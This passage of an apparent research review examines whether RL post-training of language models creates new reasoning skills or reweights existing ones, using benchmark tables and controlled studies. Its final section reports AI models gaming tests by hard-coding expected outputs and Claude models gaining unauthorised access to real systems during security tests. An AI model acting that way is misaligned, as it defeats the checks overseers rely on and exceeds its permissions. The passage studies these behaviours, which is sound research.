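| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
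| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra compute, recovered 67%. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi is mostly due to a bad RL run, since GRPO left that model worse at programming than it was before training.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the MATH-500 test on three other base models, power sampling added only 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of RL's gain. One reason is that their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, so the baseline included some of the gain from lowering the temperature. On AIME, the advantage disappeared. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0%, greedy decoding 16.7% and the RL model 23.1%. On AIME 2025, power sampling and greedy decoding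 both scored about 13%, and the RL model scored 22.9%. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling on both tests.

Sharpening helps only when likely responses tend to be right. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gain in true reward depends on how strongly correctness and log-probability vary together. Suppose a model gives a correct response with probability 0.2 and one particular wrong response with probability 0.4. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong response 16 times as likely as the correct one, instead of twice as likely. A verifier would reject the wrong response however likely it was. A base model that fails 90% of the time on AIME probably gives a wrong response more probability than the correct one on many problems.

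The sampler also handled long responses poorly. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) shows that samplers of this kind don't converge to the power distribution, so the AIME result doesn't isolate the effect of sharpening. That paper instead trains a model to match the distribution, and finds modest gains that vary by model and are no larger than those from best-of-n sampling.

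### Sharpening compared with true rewards

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) removed the sampler from the comparison by using RL for both methods. One run rewarded correct responses, and another rewarded responses that were likely under the starting model. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the maths competitions AIME and HMMT.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
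|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Power sampling | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| RL for likelihood, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| RL for likelihood, final checkpoint | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| RL for correctness, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 29.0 | 16.6 |
| RL for correctness, final checkpoint | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

Training for likelihood helped at first and then made the model much worse, while its reward kept rising. This happened because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so short responses tend to be more likely. Ten tokens with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000, while a careful solution of 1,000 tokens at 99% each has a joint probability of about 1 in 23,000. When Mittal and colleagues made every training response the same length, the collapse disappeared. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which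 scored 38.2% on MATH-500 before training, then ended at 44.5% instead of 1.9%.

Likelihood training recovered 42% of the best correctness-trained model's gain on AIME 2024 when it was stopped at the right moment, but finding that moment requires checking answers. Sharpening was more competitive on easier problems. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 69.2% with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses as it generates text, and 66.9% with RL for correctness.

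These results count against the idea that RL only sharpens, but not against the reweighting claim. Training with a verifier can make a rare correct response common, which sharpening can't do, but the model doesn't have to produce anything new for this to happen. Filtering uses the same information about correctness. The study didn't include RFT, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage over sharpening could be had from filtering alone.

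### How much of the gain is formatting

A verifier can miss a correct answer if it isn't in the expected format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated formatting from reasoning by scoring the responses of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in three ways. Strict accuracy, like the training reward, requires the right answer in the required tags or box. Lenient accuracy accepts the right answer in any format. The tag rate is the share of responses that use the required format, whether or not the answer is right.

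| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After short RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Short training more than tripled strict accuracy but raised lenient accuracy by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. By that formula, better formatting alone would have produced about 87% of the increase in strict accuracy.

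Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks activations down into features, many of which a person can recognise. They trained a single SAE on the starting model and every RL checkpoint together, because separate SAEs would number their features differently. RL mostly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps. It weakened features for the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

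The last row of the table shows the starting model after steering, which means adding the strengthened features to its activations. Steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, according to the paper's summary, but the table shows that most of the recovered gain is formatting. Features tied to arithmetic were harder to transfer. Removing them from the RL model lowered its accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered only 6 of about 34 points.

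A longer run gave a different result. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that comparison, and the tag rate was 98.3%. Some of the 10.8-point gain probably comes from better reasoning. But lenient scoring doesn't completely remove the effect of formatting, because it uses the last number in a response that has no tag or box, and a rambling response may end on the wrong number.

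To test whether RL had made new problems solvable, Du and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong with greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. The model before RL solved all 29 within 64 samples. This fits the reweighting claim, but the test was easy to pass. Before RL, the model solved these problems in 23.5% of samples on average, and a problem with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64 samples.

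Worked examples in the prompt can also teach a model the format without any training. In the same study, adding them raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the RL model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, a harder test, they raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Prompting therefore recovered 97% of RL's gain on GSM8K and 36% on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat this prompting baseline before anyone claims that it improves reasoning.

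### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed correctness from the reward in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, changing only what earned a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
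| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer. They suggest this still helps because many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from most of these rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse unless the reward contained real information about the answer. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than true answers changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and true answers did clearly better.

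Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of these responses and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points. Forcing every response to start with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points with no training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points, because that model had no useful code reasoning to bring out.

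On average, a random reward should not push the model in any direction, but clipping favours whatever the model already does often, as Park and colleagues also found. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no consistent gain, and accuracy rose or fell by chance.

### What later controls found

The low starting score explains part of the effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

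Memorisation may explain some of Qwen's gains from random and wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a test that gives models the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random and wrong rewards push Qwen towards retrieving memorised answers. If so, memorisation could also explain some of power sampling's success with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, since a model gives high probability to solutions it has memorised.

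*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy. The researchers believe Qwen had not seen the training problems, but it could still have memorised the test problems, since the known leaks concern test sets such as MATH-500. Chaudhry avoided this problem by using newly generated counting puzzles, and found that a random reward made the model much worse at them.

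Random rewards can also work on models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on prompts in which random tokens replaced the maths question, and set the reward by coin toss. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The outcome was very different without that instruction. Neither the random tokens nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have drawn on abilities the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to explain the gains, and describes the cause as unsettled. Shao and colleagues still attribute the effect to clipping in their February 2026 revision, and warn that Qwen can show large gains without a real improvement in capability.

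True rewards are still useful. When Shao and colleagues rewarded responses only if they contained no Python, the box reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for correct answers still did. When they rewarded correct answers without this restriction, code reasoning rose sharply at first, then declined as the model became more accurate without code.

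## When reinforcement learning produces new skills

As in the six-move puzzle, training that only improves single steps can enable a model to solve a whole task. Suppose a task takes five steps in a row, and the starting model gets each step right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task once in 100,000 attempts ($0.1^5$). Training on easier tasks then raises the success rate on each step to 80%, and the model completes the whole task in 33% of attempts ($0.8^5$). An eightfold improvement on each step has made the complete solution about 33,000 times as likely. The starting model had only a 1% chance of solving the task even once in 1,024 attempts, so the complete solution is a new skill when measured with that many attempts.

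### Testing the multiplication argument

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a general form of this argument and test it in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four unusual algebraic systems, with 3,200 problems from each. In one system, the model adds movements along a line, with the distances written in a letter code for base 7. The test problems chained two to five operations, and the models had never practised chaining during RL.

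A starting model had failed some of these problems in all 128 samples. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average within that group was about 60%. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

The threshold of 128 samples is low. In the paper's own example, a model with 30% accuracy per step on a five-step problem has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance in 1,024. The models could therefore probably have solved some of the newly solvable problems before training, given more attempts. The training reward also started near zero, even though the training problems had only one operation, so part of the gain may come from learning the notation and the answer format. Still, a rise to 60% is large. Training also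 made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered.

### Composing two functions

Multiplying step accuracies assumes the model will chain the steps when a problem requires it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, show that this assumption can fail. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of text, for example by reordering or removing characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time through RFT. It saw each function's definition while generating its solutions, but the fine-tuning prompts omitted the definitions, so it had to memorise what each function did.

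In the next stage the model saw only the functions' names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), and had to predict the output. Yuan and colleagues trained on combinations of some functions and tested on combinations of the others. The table gives approximate accuracy on those test problems, by the number of nested functions.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
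| GRPO on single functions | under 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| GRPO on pairs | 64% | 27–30% | 15% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

GRPO on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If only step accuracy mattered, the model would have solved 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. It did far worse, so it was missing something other than reliable steps. The errors support this conclusion. Before RL on pairs, the model often ignored the nesting or misunderstood how the functions related. Afterwards it made these mistakes much less often, and 55% of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong.

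The model trained on pairs had no training on triples, so its gain on triples is hard to explain as memorisation. The ability also carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had never trained on problems that combine them, reached 35% on three-level Countdown problems after RL on the string pairs.

Other studies also find that practising skills separately is often not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on pairs of mathematical skills but excluded every problem that needed both. Accuracy on each skill alone often exceeded 69%, yet the models mostly failed when a problem combined them. Yuan and colleagues think the training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training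 on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not produce the combination.

These results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose models learned only single operations and could then chain them. A plausible explanation is that Wang's test problems look like ordinary algebraic expressions, which appear in any language model's training data evaluated one operation at a time. Wang's models may therefore have already been able to chain operations and only needed to perform each one more accurately. Yuan's model was already accurate on the individual functions but did not routinely chain them.

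### Combining memory with new information

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of combination. They generated biographies of fictional people, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of the facts through fine-tuning, and supplied others in the prompt. A combined question requires facts from both sources. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model has to remember who the editor's business partner is and what job that partner has.

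The study compared several training recipes on three kinds of combined question: relation chains that appeared in the combined training data, new chains of familiar relations, and chains with a relation absent from the training questions. RL used 12,800 combined questions.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
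| SFT on combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| SFT on both kinds of data | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |
| SFT, then RL, on the separate skills | 28.4 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| SFT on the separate skills, then RL on combined questions | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |

Direct supervision on combined questions gave the best results on familiar chains and the worst on new relations, which suggests that the model had memorised routes through the data. RL more than doubled accuracy on new relations, but only for models that had learned both separate skills. Models that had learned only one generalised poorly after the same RL.

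Cheng, Yin and colleagues drew up to 512 responses per question to test whether RL had widened coverage. When RL followed SFT on the separate skills, the RL model stayed well ahead of its starting model at every number of responses. When RL followed SFT on combined questions, the starting model caught up within 32 responses. With the same algorithm and questions, whether RL appeared to add a new skill or only reweight existing responses therefore depended on the starting model.

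The paper calls RL a "synthesizer", which is a little strong. The starting model already answered 24% of the questions with new relations, so it could sometimes combine the two sources. Training on just 50 combined examples improved it noticeably, whether with RL or SFT, as one would expect if the model already had much of the ability to combine sources. SFT on a mixture of all the data also came within eight points of RL on new relations, although it used far more combined questions.

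### Held-out patterns in Countdown

A success rate doesn't measure which method a model used. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) avoids this problem by classifying every Countdown solution by its structure, so that 9/3 + 1, for example, has the pattern A/B + C. Puzzles with three or four numbers have 114 such patterns. The researchers removed A/B + C and 14 related patterns from the training data, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on the rest, and checked whether the model used the removed patterns anyway.

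The model answered each test puzzle 1,024 times before RL and 1,024 times after. With ten puzzles per pattern, it had 10,240 chances to use each pattern correctly at each stage. The table shows six of the 15 patterns.

| Held-out pattern | Correct uses before RL | Correct uses after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| (A/B + C) × D | 4 | 147 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |
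| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |

For 12 of the 15 patterns, the starting model already produced a few correct uses, so RL made a rare success common. RL also produced some successes on the other three, where the starting model had none in 10,240 attempts. That puts the starting model's average success rate below about 0.03%, and the last two patterns in the table rose to 4% and 6%. This is some of the clearest evidence that RL can produce solutions the starting model would not have found within a large, stated number of attempts.

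The starting model wrote all three patterns, 66 times in total across the test set, but never to solve a puzzle built around them. During RL, the model learned when to use them. It had plenty of relevant practice, because the 99 patterns left in the training data share many parts with these three. It recombined familiar parts in a way that earned no reward during training, which is real generalisation but far from inventing a new kind of arithmetic.

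The number of steps didn't fully determine how hard a pattern was to learn. Among four-number patterns whose main operation is division, the model was right 88% of the time when it used one with two numbers on each side, such as (A + B)/(C + D), but 61% of the time when it used one like A/(B − C/D). Both kinds need three operations, so multiplying a single per-step accuracy would give the same figure for both. The second kind forces the model to write the division sign before it has worked out the bracket. When the researchers had a larger model write each operator before both its inputs, patterns with the long part on the right were no longer much harder than those with it on the left.

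### Choosing between strategies and improving them

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Select and Improve*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in a small number system with scrambled symbols. Some problems give a starting value and ask for the result of several operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting value. A model can work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or undo them from the end, which suits the second.

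The researchers fine-tuned models on problems of two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture of the two, and then ran GRPO. The table gives accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
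| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that could already use both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to use the right one for each problem, and this accounted for most of its gain. RL also improved the strategies themselves, but only when the training problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning data. The backward-only model's accuracy rose from 39% to 96% on problems suited to working backward. No model gained a strategy it lacked before RL. The forward-only model solved 10.7% of the problems that require finding the starting value before RL and 11.0% after.

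A further experiment tested composition directly, using prompts that chained several small problems, each answer feeding into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts raised accuracy substantially if the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but had no effect if the data included only single problems, even though the model could solve every part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL does not learn composition from scratch, and acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

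### What could explain the conflict

One likely cause is the length of the compositions on which RL began. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the shortest possible compositions, and a model that knew only single functions could already solve a few of those. In *Select and Improve*, RL began with chains of three to five parts. If the model solved one in a thousand of these, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct one. The study didn't run RL on two-part chains first, so we can't tell whether the model was unable to learn composition or received too little reward to learn it.

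The starting models differed as well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 20 passes over 2,048 solutions in a rigid format. After that, the model may have rarely written anything except single-problem solutions. Yuan's model was five times as large and was fine-tuned on its own reasoning. It had presumably also seen many nested function calls in computer code during pretraining, so RL may have taught it to apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar functions.

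The other positive results also involve models with some experience of composition. The separate skills in the biography study already required chains of two to five facts, and the Countdown models trained on dozens of other ways to combine operations. None of these experiments shows composition arising in a model that never composed anything. Outcome-based RL could hardly produce that, because RL needs an occasional success to reinforce. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' conclusions suggest. RL can extend composition to new functions, new combinations and longer chains, provided some rollouts already compose successfully.

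### Whether filtering reaches the same skills

The six-move puzzle showed that repeated filtering can build new skills in principle, but it did much worse than GRPO in the experiments that compared the two. Yuan and colleagues ran several rounds of RFT on the same pairs of functions and gained little after the first. Multi-round RFT uses staler samples than GRPO does, which may explain part of the 49-point gap on new pairs, but that gap is much larger than in most comparisons on ordinary maths problems.

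Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, compared what a model learns from RFT and from RL. They pretrained a small model on chains of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote. The reward depended only on the final answer. The model trained with RFT improved early and then levelled off, while the one trained with RL went on to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples.

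RL first made the individual rewriting rules more reliable. The model then began to merge several rules into a single valid step, and reused these shortcuts on other problems. RFT explored as much as RL did, but many of its shortcuts were invalid. This is probably because RFT keeps samples that contain an invalid step if their final answer is correct, and discards the samples where the same step leads to a wrong answer. GRPO uses those failed samples to penalise the step.

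The pattern held for a real language model. On a task that involved simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B rarely found valid compressed solutions in 1,024 attempts, but after training with GRPO it found them within 16. The learned shortcuts also worked with new variable names and on a type of simplification that training had never required.

So the case for RL over filtering looks stronger for new skills than for average accuracy on familiar benchmarks. But the evidence comes from only two controlled comparisons, and neither rules out that filtering would close much of the gap if it used fresh samples at every step and better checks on the reasoning.

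### Pretraining exposure and the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied what a model had learned before RL. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128. They counted a response as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses could not inflate the scores.

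On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on longer problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard produced much smaller gains.

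Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the useful range the "edge of competence" and argue that it reconciles the field's opposing results. Yue and colleagues tested models on standard maths and programming problems, which pretraining covers heavily, so RL had little coverage left to add. Studies that report new skills mostly use tasks on which the starting model has room to improve. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including the finding in *Select and Improve* that RL on problems as easy as the fine-tuning data did not improve either strategy. But Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models are tiny and were pretrained only on the study's own problems, so the exact boundaries won't carry over to large models.

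A second experiment changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. Pretraining covered one setting fully and the other only through the simplest two-operation problems. When those problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the model's skill to the second setting, even though half the RL problems used it. At 1%, RL succeeded on problems of up to 20 operations.

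The researchers suggest choosing RL problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within several, then measuring again as it improves. The starting model can therefore already solve the training problems, and the new skills appear on harder problems that it could not have trained on at first.

### Problems with no correct rollout

The five-step example shows why the order of training matters. The table shows the share of eight-rollout groups that give GRPO a learning signal because they contain both successes and failures.

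| Accuracy on each step | One-step tasks | Three-step tasks | Five-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 99% | 66% | 22% |
| 80% | 83% | 99% | 96% |

At 10% accuracy per step, only the one-step tasks teach the model much. At 50%, the three-step tasks are useful as well, and at 80%, almost every group on the five-step tasks gives a signal. A curriculum that moves from short tasks to long ones keeps giving the model problems it solves some of the time. Yuan's results suggest adding short combinations early, since single steps alone may not teach the model to chain them.

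Partial credit can also get learning started. *RL Grokking Recipe* used it on programming puzzles that a small model had never solved in 128 attempts. The first stage rewarded programs for the tests they passed, so a nearly correct program scored higher than a useless one. A later stage rewarded only complete solutions. With partial credit, however, a model can learn to earn only the easy part of the reward. In the Countdown study, a correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 and a correct solution another 0.9, and the smaller models often learned to format their answers correctly without solving the puzzle.

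Easier problems didn't help those runs. When Park, Kaur and Arora trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on three-number puzzles, or removed the hardest patterns, all three runs stayed stuck. With only four-number puzzles, all three succeeded, although the starting model's pass@32 on such puzzles was close to zero. A curriculum can therefore be too easy as well as too hard. The four-number result may still fit the edge-of-competence rule, because a model that rarely solves any given problem can still produce some correct answers across a large batch. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 256 puzzles with 16 rollouts each would contain at least one correct answer about a third of the time.

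If no rollout in any batch succeeds, RL needs outside help. In Qu's experiments in *Primitives and Paths*, a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills provided this help. The two-part chains in *Select and Improve* had the same effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that an intermediate stage of ordinary next-token training on problems near the edge of the model's ability, followed by RL, beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems with the same amount of compute. In all three cases, supervised training made a first success likely enough for RL to build on.

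### The mathematical proofs of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) in Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

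These proofs show that trained AI systems can reach results no human had reached, so they can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. But whether RL created a new skill depends on what the same model could do before RL, and it might already have been able to produce a result that was new to mathematics.

Small gains in reliability could explain much of the success on long proofs. If a proof needs 1,000 correct steps in a row, raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from about one in 23,000 to 37%. A proof checker also helps, because it lets the model retry a failed step without starting over. With a checker for every step, even the five-step task at 10% accuracy would take about 50 attempts at single steps, instead of 100,000 attempts at the whole task. Search and tools can therefore make a result achievable without any change to the model.

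A five-page argument is harder to explain this way, since its difficulty probably lies in a few unusual ideas rather than the number of steps. RL may have made the model more likely to try such ideas, or pretraining may have supplied them and a large search found them. The published result would be the same either way. Human guidance makes the Riemann proof even harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of steering the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

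No laboratory appears to have reported how its model performed on these problems before RL. The closest public comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, covers much older models and uses overall capability scores. A useful test would give the pre-RL model the same tools, guidance and computing budget, with a prompt format that suits it, and count how often it finds the key steps of each proof.

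## How training on rewarded samples brings out dispositions

Training that rewards correct answers can also change behavior that nobody scored. If confident answers pass the verifier more often than hesitant ones, training makes the model more confident, whether or not the developer wanted that. We can estimate how fast such a trait can grow on the training prompts with simple arithmetic, but whether it spreads to other prompts depends on what the model associates with it.

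### How a filter changes an unscored trait

Let $q$ be the share of sampled responses that have some trait. Responses with the trait pass the filter at rate $a_1$, and the rest pass at rate $a_0$. The trait's share among the kept responses is then

$$q' = \frac{q\,a_1}{q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0},$$

where the denominator is the overall acceptance rate.

Suppose 2% of a coding model's responses cheat by hard-coding the expected test outputs. Cheating responses pass 90% of the time and honest ones 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, 18 of the 20 cheating ones pass, along with 294 of the 980 honest ones. Filtering keeps these 312 responses, and 5.8% of them cheat. Each round of filtering and retraining triples the odds that a response cheats, so the share of cheating responses reaches 16% after two rounds, 36% after three and 62% after four.

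This growth requires the pass rates to stay at 90% for cheating and 30% for honest code. If the model trained on a single problem and fitted the kept responses perfectly, every response would pass after the first round, and cheating would stay at 5.8%. The difference in pass rates persists if each round brings new problems that honest code still usually fails. Cheating therefore grows most when the model isn't learning to solve the problems properly.

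A trait unrelated to reward has $a_1 = a_0$, so its share stays the same on average, although it can drift by chance when samples are few. A trait that lowers the pass rate becomes rarer.

Filtering for success can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the success. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, and those responses were correct about twice as often as the others. By the formula, one round of filtering for correct answers would raise the share with Python to 80%. This fits the early rise in code use that Shao and colleagues saw under GRPO. The later fall also fits, since the advantage of using code had shrunk by then.

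RL with a KL penalty moves traits in the same direction as filtering. In the cheating example, the optimum at $b = 0.5$ has a cheating share of 4.5%, a little below the 5.8% from one round of filtering. Without a penalty, a policy gradient keeps raising the share as long as cheating gets more reward than honest code.

Anthropic looked for this kind of growth in 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Some of the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing the task. The same habit appeared in transcripts from RL training but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. The formula predicts a flat rate for a trait unrelated to reward. However, a flat rate could also result from opposing effects that cancel out, since Anthropic found that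 adding more alignment training to the RL mix made biased reasoning rarer.

### The persona selection model

The formula covers only the prompts used in training, while a disposition shows up across many prompts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of how behaviour spreads from the training prompts to others. In this theory, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which answers the user. Training on a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that response.

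The theory allows for post-training to teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a particular developer's tools. A stricter version, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning", treats each training example as evidence about which character is speaking. The model shifts probability towards the characters who would have written the example, roughly following Bayes' rule. This is the trait-share formula with a character in place of the trait and the character's chance of writing the example in place of the pass rate.

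For example, suppose a malicious character starts with 1% of the probability and an ordinary assistant with 99%. When asked for code, the malicious character slips in a security hole half the time, and the ordinary assistant does so by mistake 1% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the malicious character's share to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. That character would then also answer questions unrelated to code. Real fine-tuning moves far more slowly, but this is how the theory explains emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

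### Evidence for and against elicitation

The theory works best if post-training mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence for and against this. In support, they note that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training, so most internal features keep their meaning. Lu and colleagues found that a direction in the activations separating Assistant-like characters from others already exists before post-training. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining.

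*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned models. This shows that the information is present before post-training, but not that the model's behaviour depends on it.

By contrast, Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Post-trained models also have some features that their base models lack, often related to refusals, though one study found that these new features made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may detect inherited features more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable to their theory.

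One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the strict version, in which post-training changes only the Assistant character and so should not affect how the model predicts a coin toss in the user's message. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails, then had the model continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, and they consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

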